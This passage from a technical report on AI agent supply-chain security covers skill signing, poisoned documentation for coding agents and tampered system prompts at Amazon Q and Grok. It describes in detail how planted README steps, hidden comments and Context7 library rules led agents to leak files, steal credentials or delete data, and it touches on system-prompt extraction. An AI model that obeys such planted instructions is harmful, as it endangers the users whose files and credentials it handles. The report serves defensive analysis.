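The "declared" level is also hard to reconcile with the argument about signatures. At this level, a signer's word is enough to stop the questions about listed actions. Metere would answer that the signer has attested to examining the skill, which a bare signature doesn't do. That difference matters if the signer is careful, but the runtime can't distinguish a careful examination from a hurried one, and anyone who steals the signer's key can claim the same level. The scheme shifts trust from the skill's publisher to whoever the operator allows to declare skills safe, which helps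 mainly when those are different people.

### Comparing the log with what changed

The runtime keeps a log of the irreversible actions it approved and carried out. For a skill to reach the "tested" level, every change in a chosen set of files must match an entry in this log, and every entry must match a change in the files. Metere reduces the observed changes and the log entries to lists of operations and targets, and requires the two lists to be equal.

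Suppose the expenses skill asks to delete old-draft.txt from a folder, and the runtime approves and logs the deletion. A checker then compares the folder with an earlier copy. If only old-draft.txt is missing, the run passes. If receipts.txt is missing too, the run fails because that deletion has no log entry. If old-draft.txt is still there, the run fails because the logged deletion didn't happen. If receipts.txt was deleted by mistake instead of old-draft.txt, the run fails for both reasons.

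The criterion doesn't check the content a skill writes. If the runtime approves a change to report.txt and the skill enters a false total, the run still passes because the operation and the file both match. A skill that only reads files and leaks their contents through a hidden channel also passes. Metere acknowledges both gaps. Sending an email changes no file, so a legitimate, approved email would fail the comparison unless the checker also monitors something like an outbox.

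Metere tested the criterion in 27,000 simulated runs, each with 10 to 200 files and two to eight agents whose roles inclined them to delete or edit files. The test software introduced one of four faults, such as a secret change or a false log entry, in four-fifths of the runs and no fault in the rest. The criterion flagged every fault and raised no false alarms.

Perfect scores are unsurprising, because the four faults are the mismatches that the criterion defines as failures. The test also approved every irreversible request. In the fault-free runs, agents could delete files and still pass, because the log accurately recorded the deletions. The criterion therefore shows that the log is accurate. A harmful skill would pass if all its actions appeared in the log, so the "tested" level still depends on someone having chosen sensible capabilities.

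In a second, more realistic experiment, models from ten families produced 9,724 requests, about half of them intended as attacks, for software connected to the messaging services Discord and Telegram. The original software blocked none of the attacks. Enclawed's open-source version, which also scans for sensitive data, blocked 76.3% with no false alarms. Adding a monitor of the agent's behaviour raised this to 80.2%, with false alarms on 0.6% of legitimate requests.

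Metere attributes the misses to attacking models that refused or produced harmless requests, and reports that the software caught every request containing a fault. That explanation is plausible, but it depends on counting an attack as real only if it fits the same categories of fault. Neither experiment put published skills through the whole process from signing to daily use.

### SkillFortify's analysis, lockfile and trust score

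Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tries to establish what a skill could do in any run, whereas running the skill shows only what it did that time. The resulting tool, SkillFortify, uses abstract interpretation, which analyzes a simplified version of a program that covers all its possible runs.

SkillFortify rates access to each resource as none, read, write or admin. Suppose a skill declares read access to files and no access to the network, but its script uploads a file on the last day of each month. A test on the tenth would miss the upload. The analysis covers both branches of the script, so it detects that one needs more access than the skill declared. Bhardwaj offers a proof that a skill the analysis reports as safe can't exceed its declared capabilities.

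This guarantee holds only within the mathematical model, which assumes, among other things, that the sandbox works perfectly. It also covers only permissions, so it can't establish that a skill's author has good intentions. A backup skill may legitimately declare that it reads files and uses the network, but a skill that steals files needs the same two permissions.

SkillFortify also chooses versions for skills that depend on other skills. It turns the version requirements and security limits into a logic problem and solves it to find a set of versions that satisfies them all. It solved problems with 1,000 skills and dependencies in a median of 27 milliseconds. It records the chosen versions in a lockfile so that colleagues install the same set. Lockfiles for MCP tools mainly record digests, whereas this one also records each skill's trust score and whether it passed the analysis.

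The trust score combines evidence about a skill's origin, behaviour, community and history. Scores multiply along a chain of dependencies. For example, if a skill with a score of 0.9 depends on one with 0.8, which depends on another with 0.7, the chain scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50. The score of an unmaintained skill falls over time.

Bhardwaj proves that more positive evidence never lowers a score. This is sensible if the evidence is genuine, but the attackers behind ClawHavoc reportedly inflated their download counts, and fake popularity can only help under such a rule. A page of correct instructions may need no changes for years, but the penalty for age means its author would have to publish pointless updates to protect the score. Each update would trigger a new approval for users who pin the skill.

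On Bhardwaj's own benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and reached an F1 score of 96.15%, which implies that it caught 250 of the malicious skills and missed 20. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 270 harmless skills tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. On a marketplace the size of ClawHub, that would mean hundreds of false alarms.

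The benchmark supports the tool as a whole more than its formal methods. According to the paper's abstract, the part of the analysis that traces how information flows through a skill caught nothing that a search for known patterns had missed. The introduction contains the opposite claim, but the abstract's negative result is more specific and probably the one to believe. The lack of new detections matters because Bhardwaj criticises other scanners for relying on such patterns.

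SkillFortify doesn't sign anything yet. Bhardwaj postponed signatures to a second version, though the lockfile has fields for them and the trust score can account for them. A team can use the lockfile to install the same skill that SkillFortify analysed, but needs another way to confirm who published it.

### Proofs cover the scripts and miss the prose

A proof-carrying skill would include a mathematical proof about its own behaviour. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which the author constructs the proof and the user's software only has to check it. The user doesn't need to trust the author, because a false proof fails the check. SkillFortify's certificates and Metere's "formal" level are steps toward proof-carrying skills, although Metere calls the level aspirational.

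Such a proof can show that a script never opens a network connection, but it can't show the same for SKILL.md, because English sentences have no fixed effect for a proof to describe. If SKILL.md contains an instruction to send the receipts to an outside address, the agent can follow it using its own tools, without running the script. Unit 42 notes that a skill's behaviour is split between its code and its natural-language instructions, while the metadata only declares what the skill is supposed to do. In most of the ClawHavoc skills, the harmful part was in the instructions, so a proof about their scripts would have shown almost nothing about whether the skills were safe.

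A runtime can still enforce limits on the agent itself. If it blocks all network access while the expenses skill is active, the wording of SKILL.md no longer affects that risk. A proof could then cover the runtime's controls, which are ordinary code.

### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA distributes signed skills that teach agents to use its software. According to its developer blog, each NVIDIA-verified skill is scanned, signed and accompanied by a skill card, which covers details such as the skill's owner, dependencies and known limitations. However, an undated copy of the catalogue's introduction on a mirror site lists signatures for every published NVIDIA skill as future work. That copy is probably older than the blog post, because it also lists skill cards as unfinished. Users can check whether a particular skill is signed by looking for its signature file.

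NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes signatures in the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which extends Sigstore's bundles so that one signature can cover a whole folder. The signature is in a separate file, skill.oms.sig, beside SKILL.md. By default, the signature covers every other file in the folder, including scripts, reference documents and images.

To verify a skill, the user:

1. Downloads the skill, with its signature file.
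2. Obtains NVIDIA's root certificate, nv-agent-root-cert.pem.
3. Installs a compatible program, such as model-signing.
4. Gives the program the folder, the signature and the certificate.

The fourth step is a single-command check that fails if anyone has changed a signed file or added a new one. The `--ignore-unsigned-files` option permits additions, but NVIDIA advises against using it for production releases without a documented reason. An added file can be dangerous even when the original files are intact, because Python scripts often load helper files from their own folder and an attacker may be able to add one that a signed script then runs.

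The certificate is the weakest point in these instructions because users download it from NVIDIA's public skills repository on GitHub. An intruder in that repository could replace both the certificate and everything it is meant to check. An agent card's key file has the same weakness when it is hosted on the provider's own website. Companies should therefore obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another channel, and install it on their machines themselves.

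The instructions also don't include a check that the skill is the latest version, so an old release passes, as with signed tool definitions and agent cards. Anyone who had already seen the newer release could detect this from Metere's version number.

According to NVIDIA's description of its trust pipeline, a team signs a skill's folder only after evaluating the skill and completing its skill card. The team first runs SkillEvaluator, a program whose checks include a SkillSpector scan, and then fixes any serious findings or records why it accepts them. The evaluation also has an agent attempt the same tasks with and without the skill. The published report on an NVIDIA-verified skill compares the results on five qualities, including correctness, security and efficiency. A skill that doesn't improve the agent's work isn't ready for release, however well it does on security.

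NVIDIA signs these skills after a stated set of checks, so its signature means more than a publisher's signature on ClawHub would, but NVIDIA warns that signing doesn't prove a skill is safe. The scan alone is a modest safeguard, since SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's review classed as malicious. But the skills come from NVIDIA's product teams, so malicious strangers are a much smaller risk than on an open marketplace. Honest mistakes and compromised employee accounts are likelier problems, and the evaluation and review have some chance of catching both.

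If a company edits a signed skill, perhaps to add its own server names, NVIDIA's signature will no longer match. The company then has to review the edited folder and sign it with its own key. Turning off verification for that skill would be easier, but later changes by anyone else would go undetected.

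## Documentation and API specifications supplied to coding agents

A skill usually comes as a whole folder, so users can check the author's signature on their own machines, but documentation often arrives in pieces. A coding agent that needs to know how a software library works may receive three paragraphs from a page that dozens of people have edited, along with another model's summary. It then writes code and runs commands based on that text.

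### How agents get documentation, and why they follow it

An agent working in a downloaded repository often starts with the README, the introductory file that usually contains the setup steps. It can also fetch a page from the library's website, or query a documentation service that returns the best-matching passages from a large index. For web APIs, it may read an OpenAPI specification, a JSON or YAML file with a prose description of each request and reply. The API contract that ETDI hashes usually takes this form.

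Documentation and API specifications enter the model's context while the agent works, as file contents or tool call results. Pinning the documentation tool's definition doesn't verify the text it returns, because the definition stays the same while the tool returns a different answer for every question.

Training agents to ignore instructions in documentation wouldn't work either. Someone who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation steps, even though they were written by a stranger. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Trusted Executor Dilemma", since a malicious setup step can look just like a legitimate one.

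Documentation can also do harm without containing a suspicious command. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attack that plants poisoned manuals in the collection a code-writing model searches. The poisoned manuals ranked above the clean ones, and models recommended the software packages the attacker had chosen, often without a warning. A developer who accepts the suggestion installs the attacker's package.

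### Context7 and its custom instructions

Context7, run by Upstash, is a documentation service that agents reach over MCP. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, its server had around 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million downloads. A sample instruction file, Awesome Copilot's *Context7*, has agents consult the service without being asked for "authoritative" documentation, including for security-critical code. Context7 describes its projects as "community-contributed" in a disclaimer quoted by Backslash Security.

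Shannon acknowledges in *Quality and Safety in Context7* that anyone can submit a repository or website to Context7. A library's owner can then claim it by adding a public key to context7.json in the repository. This proves that the claimant can edit the repository, but an attacker can pass the same check with their own repository.

A library's owner can also write rules for coding agents that use the library, and Context7 adds these rules to the documentation it returns. If the owner manages settings through a web panel instead of the file, the rules may never appear in the repository's public history, where other contributors could question them.

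In 2026, Noma Security disclosed that Context7 was passing harmful rules on to agents. VulnCheck, which publishes security advisories, credits the discovery to Noma's researcher Eli Ainhorn. The attack works like this:

1. An attacker adds harmful rules to a library on Context7.
2. A developer asks an agent for help with that library, and the agent sends Context7 a routine request.
3. Context7 returns the documentation and the rules together.
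4. The agent follows the rules with its own tools.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use this flaw to steal credentials from a project's environment files, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and to delete files on the developer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical and reported in March that nobody was known to have exploited it. VulnCheck rated it medium, at 6.4 out of 10, assuming that the attacker needs an account and that a user has to do something, such as ask about the library. VulnCheck rated the damage as none for Context7 itself and high for the systems connected to it.

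Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), published a few months earlier, described a detection model that scanned every snippet of documentation before storing it. But according to NVD, the custom instructions were unsanitized, so they evidently reached agents by a route that the scan didn't cover.

The attacker also needs agents to choose his library. Upstash gave the example of a copy of the documentation for Next.js, a popular web framework, that was described as the "most comprehensive and trustable" version and had three more snippets than the original. Context7 now gives each source a reputation score based on signals such as the account's age, stars and followers. This should stop careless imitators, but attacks also come from established accounts. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) studied hidden attacks in GitHub issues and pull requests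 and found that the accounts behind them had a median age of 2.8 years.

A verified badge may not help much. According to Shannon, a library could earn one just because its owner had claimed it. Context7 now has owners apply for the badge after claiming a library, and lets teams restrict their agents to verified libraries.

Upstash now checks each new set of rules before using it. According to Context7's guide for library owners, Upstash refuses rules that read credentials, send data to an outside destination or run downloaded scripts. If one rule fails, Context7 applies none of the set and removes the library's earlier rules. It also checks new library titles and descriptions and refuses any that contain instructions to agents.

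These checks address what NVD describes, but they would probably miss a rule that recommends a malicious package for handling logins, because it looks like ordinary advice. An attacker can also read the rejections in the library's logs and try new wording, as with OpenAI's plugin scans. Context7's *Prompt Injection Detection* claims that its two-stage filter "ensures" that documentation is safe. It gives no error rates, and no scanner in the earlier sections came close to such a guarantee.

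A signature wouldn't have caught this attack, because the rules could come from the library's genuine owner and Context7 did send them. Pinning the server software wouldn't have caught it either, because the rules come from Context7's online service and can change while the installed program stays the same, even though the vulnerability records list versions up to 2.1.2 as affected. Returning the rules separately, labelled with their author, would have helped more, because a client could then have shown them to the user or left them out.

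### Instructions planted in README files

Kao and colleagues tested how often an agent follows a harmful setup step. They collected 500 READMEs from GitHub projects with at least ten stars and added plausible instructions that would leak a private file. An agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 worked through them with full access to a computer. The main tests used three random samples of 200 READMEs per condition. An attack counted as successful only if the file reached the researchers' server, and success rates reached 85%. Plain commands worked better than polite suggestions, which the agent tended to treat as optional.

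In a smaller test, the researchers moved the instruction to linked pages. Uploads succeeded in six of seven runs when the instruction was in the README, in all seven when it was one or two links away, and in three of seven when it was four links away. Kao and colleagues suggest that agents should follow at most one level of links. That limit would still allow the attack from one link away, which succeeded in all seven runs.

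They also tested four other models in a simulation, with 150 runs each, and counted an attack as successful if the model called a function that would leak data. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest Claude models followed poisoned tool descriptions in under 2% of runs in the July 2026 experiment described above. But a plausible setup step may be harder to resist than those attacks. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Opus read a README carefully and then ran its setup script, and neither Opus nor Sonnet inspected the script in any run.

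The task the user requests also affects how often attacks succeed and how often the agent flags them. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted harmful content in repositories, including configuration and test files. When the task was to set up the software's environment, 29.6% of attacks succeeded, and the agent raised an alert in 30.9% of runs. When the task was to run the tests, 44.7% succeeded, and the agent raised an alert in 8.2% of runs. The agent seems to have treated setup files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. Some attacks succeeded even though the agent never read the file, presumably because installation and test programs run certain files automatically.

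Human reviewers did no better in Kao and colleagues' study. Fifteen participants, mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds, each reviewed three poisoned READMEs, and none identified the planted instruction as suspicious. In 40% of the reviews, participants commented only on grammar or awkward wording. The researchers had asked them to improve the documents' clarity and hadn't mentioned security, so the task resembled how people normally read a README but is a poor guide to what a security reviewer would find. Because the sample was small, the true detection rate for casual readers could also be nearly one in five.

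Automated detection gave mixed results:

| Detector | Harmless READMEs flagged | Harmful instruction in the README caught | Harmful instruction on a linked page caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Filter that blocks code | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that no detector was reliable, but GPT-4o did well when the instruction was visible to it. It did badly when the instruction was on a linked page, though a scanner could fetch and read those pages too. Every result is a multiple of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten documents of each kind.

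Hidden attacks in real READMEs appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of GitHub's two million most-starred repositories for text that GitHub doesn't display but a model can read. They found hidden text aimed at AI in 107 repositories. Most of it was meant to steer what agents write or do, for example by instructing them to load a project's documentation. Only four repositories contained attacks, and two of those were renamed copies of the other two. In one of the originals, the project's lead developer had hidden an instruction to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other contained a hidden instruction for coding agents to download and run a training program without asking the user for confirmation.

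In 105 of the 107 repositories, the text was in HTML comments, which don't appear on the rendered page. A client could remove these comments before the model reads a README. Nakibly and Babo took the 43 attacks they had found in issues and pull requests and replayed them against five models. One small model followed 19% of them, and no attack succeeded after the comments were removed. Removing comments would interfere with projects that use them to coordinate their own agents. It also doesn't stop harmful steps in visible text, which Kao and colleagues used in their experiment and the census didn't count.

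### What happens to a signature when a page is split

A documentation service changes text before delivering it. Context7 divides each library's documentation into snippets, removes near-duplicates and has language models write a description for each snippet. By default it keeps only the newest version, so a developer using an older release may get instructions for a newer one.

Suppose the authors of a weather library sign a page, P, made up of three passages:

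- p₁: "Install the library and create an access key."
- p₂: "Use the next setting only for tests on your own computer."
- p₃: "To turn off certificate checks, set verify to false."

The signature covers a digest of the whole documentation page. Suppose a developer's agent asks how to fix a certificate error, and the service returns only one passage from that page. The client computes the digest of the passage, which doesn't match the signed digest. Verification fails even though nobody has changed the text, and the client can't distinguish this from a forgery.

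The table compares three ways to restore some of the lost provenance.

| Approach | What the client can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The authors sign each passage | The authors wrote p₃ | That p₃ makes sense without p₂ |
| The service records the source and version | The original page contains p₃, if the client fetches that page and checks σ | Anything, if the service invents the record and nobody fetches the page |
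| The service signs its output | The service sent this exact text | That the authors wrote it, or that it is safe |

Signing each passage works offline, but here the client would accept p₃ without the warning in p₂. The agent might then follow a genuine sentence and turn off certificate checks in a live product. The authors would also have to divide the page exactly as the service does. They could avoid thousands of separate signatures by putting the passages in a Merkle tree, as transparency logs do, and signing only the top digest. For the 9,372 snippets that Upstash listed for Next.js, each snippet would need at most 14 extra digests, or about 450 bytes.

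A source record would contain the repository, the exact revision, the file and the position of the passage. The client could then fetch the original page, verify σ and find p₂ just above p₃. This requires an extra download, and it fails if the page is no longer available. The client also can't verify the descriptions that Context7's models write this way, because those aren't in the original.

The service can sign the descriptions, which protects text that passes through a cache or gateway, but it would have signed the harmful rules too. The source record seems the most useful of the three, and the service should sign it together with the passage so nobody can swap the record later. The extra downloads should be tolerable if the client fetches the page only when the agent is about to do something risky, such as change a security setting.

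Users can't pin the answers as simply as they can pin tool definitions, because two wordings of the same question may return different passages, and an owner can refresh the library's documentation at any time. Pinning the source is easier. Many software packages include their README, and a package manager that compares the whole package with a recorded digest also checks that file. An agent that reads the installed copy gets documentation for the right version, although that documentation could have been harmful from the start.

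### Pinning an OpenAPI specification

An OpenAPI specification is easier to pin because it is normally a complete file. This short example leaves out the server's address:

```yaml
openapi: 3.1.0
info:
  title: Weather API
  version: 2.3.0
paths:
  /forecast:
    get:
      description: Returns tomorrow's temperature for a city.
      parameters:
        - name: city
          in: query
          required: true
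          schema: {type: string}
      responses:
        "200":
          description: The temperature in degrees Celsius.
```

The first line gives the version of the OpenAPI format, and "2.3.0" is the provider's version number for the document. Neither number pins the text, because the provider can rewrite a description without changing either one. The description matters as much here as in a tool definition. If it included an instruction for callers to include the user's email address, an agent would probably write code that does so.

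A team should therefore store the file's digest or keep a reviewed copy beside its code. If the file comes from a Git repository, the team can also record the commit identifier, which depends on the contents. Branch and tag names are less reliable. Context7 lets owners offer older versions of their documentation by tag or branch, but a branch moves as people add commits, and anyone with enough access to the repository can move a tag. As with tool schemas, the pin must also cover any outside documents the file refers to.

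The pinned file describes only what the provider promised. If the service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit and returns 64 instead of 18, the specification's digest stays the same and the agent's code reports 64°C. As with ETDI's contract hash, the digest also stays the same if the operator starts to misuse users' data or sells the domain. The operator could also put instructions for the agent in any free-text field of a reply, such as a weather warning, and the reply would still match the specification.

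Regular test requests with known answers can reveal an honest mistake such as a change of units. A developer can also have the program reject implausible values and keep the service's free text out of the agent's context when the task only needs a number. The team has to review its pinned copy from time to time, because the provider may have changed the service for good reasons, such as retiring an insecure way to log in.

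## System prompts altered inside a vendor's own product: Amazon Q and Grok

A team can pin an API specification because it has its own copy of the file, but customers rarely have a copy of the prompts in a commercial AI product, because the vendor packs them inside a program or keeps them on its servers. Customers therefore depend on the vendor to control who edits those prompts. In July 2025, an outsider got a harmful prompt into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. In May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, without permission.

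### How a harmful prompt got into Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant made by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. One version is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request.

According to AWS's (2025) bulletin about CodeBuild, its service for building and testing software, the attacker submitted a pull request and CodeBuild automatically ran the code in it. That code copied the build machine's memory, which contained an access token for the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the token had broader permissions than it should have had, which let the attacker commit malicious code to the repository. AWS's release process then automatically included that code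 in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

The added code was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line program, an agent that can act on the user's computer. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025), the attacker aimed to delete users' files and cloud resources.

AWS reported that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from changing anything. The public vulnerability record, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, adds that the code ran when the user started the extension, but the error kept it from successfully calling the command-line program. Wiz's *CodeBreach* also reports that the code ran on users' machines. These accounts are compatible if the extension ran the code but the agent never received the prompt. None of AWS's controls stopped the attack before release, and users escaped harm because the attacker made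 a mistake.

In its first public statement, on 23 July, AWS described an attempted change that "did not affect any production services or end-users", according to a copy in TheNote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Two days later, AWS updated the statement to confirm that users had received the malicious code.

To end the attack, AWS revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 so nobody else could install it. Installed copies still contained the code, so AWS asked users to update, including anyone with a modified copy of the extension. It also published the SHA-256 digest of version 1.84.0. Companies could search their computers for that digest to find the bad release, but a modified copy would have a different digest.

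A record of who had reviewed the commit would have been the useful evidence, because AWS had never approved it. Checking the publisher before installation wouldn't have helped, because version 1.84.0 came from AWS. A digest or signature made during the release would have matched, and an accurate build record would have named the official repository.

### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

Grok answers people who mention it in posts on X, the social network that xAI owned at the time. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, according to xAI, somebody had changed the system prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its internal policies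 and bypassed its review process for prompts.

xAI did not explain how the person had been able to get around that review, as Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. It made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review "every prompt change", in the words quoted in Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*.
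- It would add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock, in addition to the existing automatic systems.

This was at least the second such change. After an earlier incident, xAI's Igor Babuschkin, in a post that Willison preserved, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) dates that incident to February 2024, but press reports put it in February 2025. If the press reports are right, xAI had two unreviewed changes in about three months.

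### How far xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish prompts, and the repository has been useful. In mid-July 2025, for example, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, and Willison could link to the exact change. By November 2025, the repository had prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. The repository still existed in May 2026, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*.

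But the published prompts were incomplete when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" had added obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid to offend people, to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human.

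Willison had first suspected that the cause was a line in the published prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims. When xAI identified the lines it considered responsible, he found that one of the main ones had never appeared in the repository's history, so people reading the published prompts could not have found it. Willison called xAI's manual updates to the repository "clearly not adequate" and suggested updating it automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

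It is harder to judge whether xAI made review compulsory. The July update may have been reviewed, but if so, the reviewers either didn't see the old instructions or didn't expect them to cause harm, and xAI's explanation doesn't make clear which.

The monitoring also had limited success. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and started investigating immediately, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. xAI therefore took at least three hours to switch off the bot after noticing the problem. A monitoring team needs the authority to restore the last good prompt before anyone knows which sentence caused the problem.

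Later incidents don't show whether xAI kept its promises, because they seem to have had other causes. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) describes an investigation in March 2026, but nobody has attributed those posts to a changed prompt. In August 2026, users put false accusations against Musk in their profiles and got Grok to repeat them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports Grok's explanation, which is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent reasons for its mistakes. Since the text came from users' profiles, tighter control over the system prompt wouldn't have prevented the incident. xAI has since changed its name, and Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, calls it SpaceXSI.

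### Controls between an edit and the model

Vendors can control changes to prompts as they usually do for code, by keeping each prompt in a version control system such as Git. The system records who made every change and when, which helps after an incident but doesn't prevent one.

Two-person approval gives more protection. GitHub, for example, can block a change to a protected branch, the copy from which a company makes releases, until a second person approves it. The rule has to cover administrators and automated accounts too, because a thief who steals an exempt account's token can bypass it. Every change to the live prompt also has to go through this approval, because an employee who can edit the prompt directly on a server can avoid review.

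Build credentials should have only the permissions they need. A read-only repository token would have been much less useful to the Amazon attacker. CodeBuild now has extra protection against memory copying in some builds, but AWS warns that contributors' code can still reach anything else in the build environment. It therefore advises customers either not to build strangers' pull requests automatically or to limit automatic builds to trusted users.

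Those restrictions are easy to get wrong. AWS (2026) reported in January that some of its repositories used too loose a filter for trusted users when deciding whose pull requests to build. AWS replaced credentials, audited its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone besides the researchers had exploited the flaw.

After two people approve a revision, the review system signs an attestation of reviewed source, which contains the revision's digest and the reviewers' names, perhaps in in-toto's format. The release system publishes only revisions that have this attestation. The build token must not be able to create attestations, or anyone who steals it can approve their own changes.

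The last control is a runtime check on the text that is about to reach the model. Suppose reviewers approve a prompt template, T, for a weather assistant, with a gap for the date, x. They record its digest, d. The finished prompt, T(x), changes every day, so its digest can't be fixed in advance. The checker instead:

1. Confirms that H(T) = d.
2. Confirms that x is a date, so nobody can put an instruction in the gap.
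3. Fills in the template itself and compares the result with the system prompt that is about to go to the model.

If another program has added old instructions, R, the system prompt is R followed by T(x), and the third step fails. The checker can then block the request or send only T(x). A check on the template file alone would have passed. Like other reference digests, d must come from an independent source, here the reviewers' record.

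The table shows what each control would probably have done in the three incidents.

| Control | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | Records the commit but doesn't stop it | Records the edit, if it went through the repository | Records the update |
| Two-person approval | Stops it, if the rule applies to the build token | Stops it, if there is no other way to edit the live prompt | Stops it only if a reviewer sees the complete prompt and objects |
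| Narrow build credentials | Stop it, because the stolen token can't write | No effect if an employee used their normal access | No effect |
| Attestation of reviewed source | Stops the release | Stops it, if the servers reject prompts without one | Misses it if reviewers approved the update |
| Runtime check of the system prompt | Probably misses it | Catches it | Catches it, if the approved template lacks the old instructions |

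The runtime check would probably have missed the Amazon prompt because the added code called the agent much as a user would. The agent has to accept new requests from its user, so it can't compare them with an approved text. Amazon needed to stop the code before release.

xAI's July incident also shows the limits of human approval. The line about replying like a human and keeping the conversation engaging looks harmless, and many reviewers would have accepted it. xAI found the lines responsible only by removing instructions and testing the effect. A vendor should therefore test the complete prompt on difficult conversations before release, in addition to having someone read it. Two-person approval also slows down urgent repairs, so a vendor might let one person restore an earlier approved version but require two for new wording.

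Better control of Grok's prompt may not have been enough to stop it from praising Hitler. Willison cites Ian Bicking's argument that a small change to their prompts wouldn't have made other companies' models do so. If Bicking is right, Grok's training was also at fault.

### Is the published prompt the one in use?

An outsider can't tell from a published prompt what a company's servers are using. Signing the published file wouldn't help, because the user receives only the reply from xAI's servers. The servers could add other instructions or use a different prompt for some users.

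People often try to extract a system prompt by asking the chatbot to repeat it. If several methods produce the same text, it is probably close to the real prompt, because models are good at copying text in their context. But the real prompt could contain a decoy and an instruction to recite it. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison later noted that the apparent refusal might have been a display fault, and that text resembling the Heavy prompt might have been ordinary Grok's prompt, found through a web search.

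A tester can also give the published prompt to the same model through xAI's API and compare the answers. This is also inconclusive, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. xAI also adds its own text to API requests, so the tester doesn't control the whole prompt.

Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading products. Anthropic's disclosures cover its website and mobile apps but not its service for developers, and Willison found that they left out the descriptions of the model's tools. Under the EU's code of practice for AI, signatories must include the system prompt in a report on each model. A regulator who could also inspect the company's servers could compare the reported prompt with the one in use, which the public can't do.

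Attested hardware could give outsiders stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor computes a digest of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip. For system prompts, this could work as follows:

1. The vendor publishes the system prompt and the program that assembles the context and runs the model.
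2. The user's client sends the server a new random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report with the random number, the program's digest and the digest of the prompt in use.
4. The client verifies the chip maker's signature and compares both digests with those of the published program and prompt.

Somebody would have to read the published program to confirm that it doesn't add instructions later. The model would also have to run inside the protected area, or the vendor could change the prompt after the check. Users would have to trust the chip maker and its defences against physical attacks. The vendor could still publish a harmful prompt and prove that the prompt was in use.

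Standards for such reports are at an early stage. Kainan and Hershman describe TRACE, a draft format that combines a model's identity, a measurement of the running software, the policy that applied and a hash of the record of tool calls. The draft was at version 0.2 and not yet ratified. The format could presumably also include a digest of the system prompt.

### Signing the parts of a prompt

A system prompt that matches the approved digest still shares the context with text from elsewhere, such as the profiles that Grok repeated. In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) proposes dividing the context into segments and signing a label for each. The label shows whether the segment contains instructions or material to work on, and how far the model should trust it.

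For example, a program that rates restaurant reviews could use two segments:

| | First segment | Second segment |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Rate this review from 1 to 5." | "The soup was excellent." |
| Type | Instructions | Content |
| Trust rating | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Source | System | User upload |

C is the text of a segment and M is its label, written in a fixed order. The software joins them, computes the SHA-256 digest and signs it with a private key, SK:

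σ = Sign(SK, H(C || M))

The application then wraps the segment in tags and writes the label and signature in the opening tag. It signs the customer's untrusted review too, but that signature confirms only that the application labeled this exact text "untrusted".

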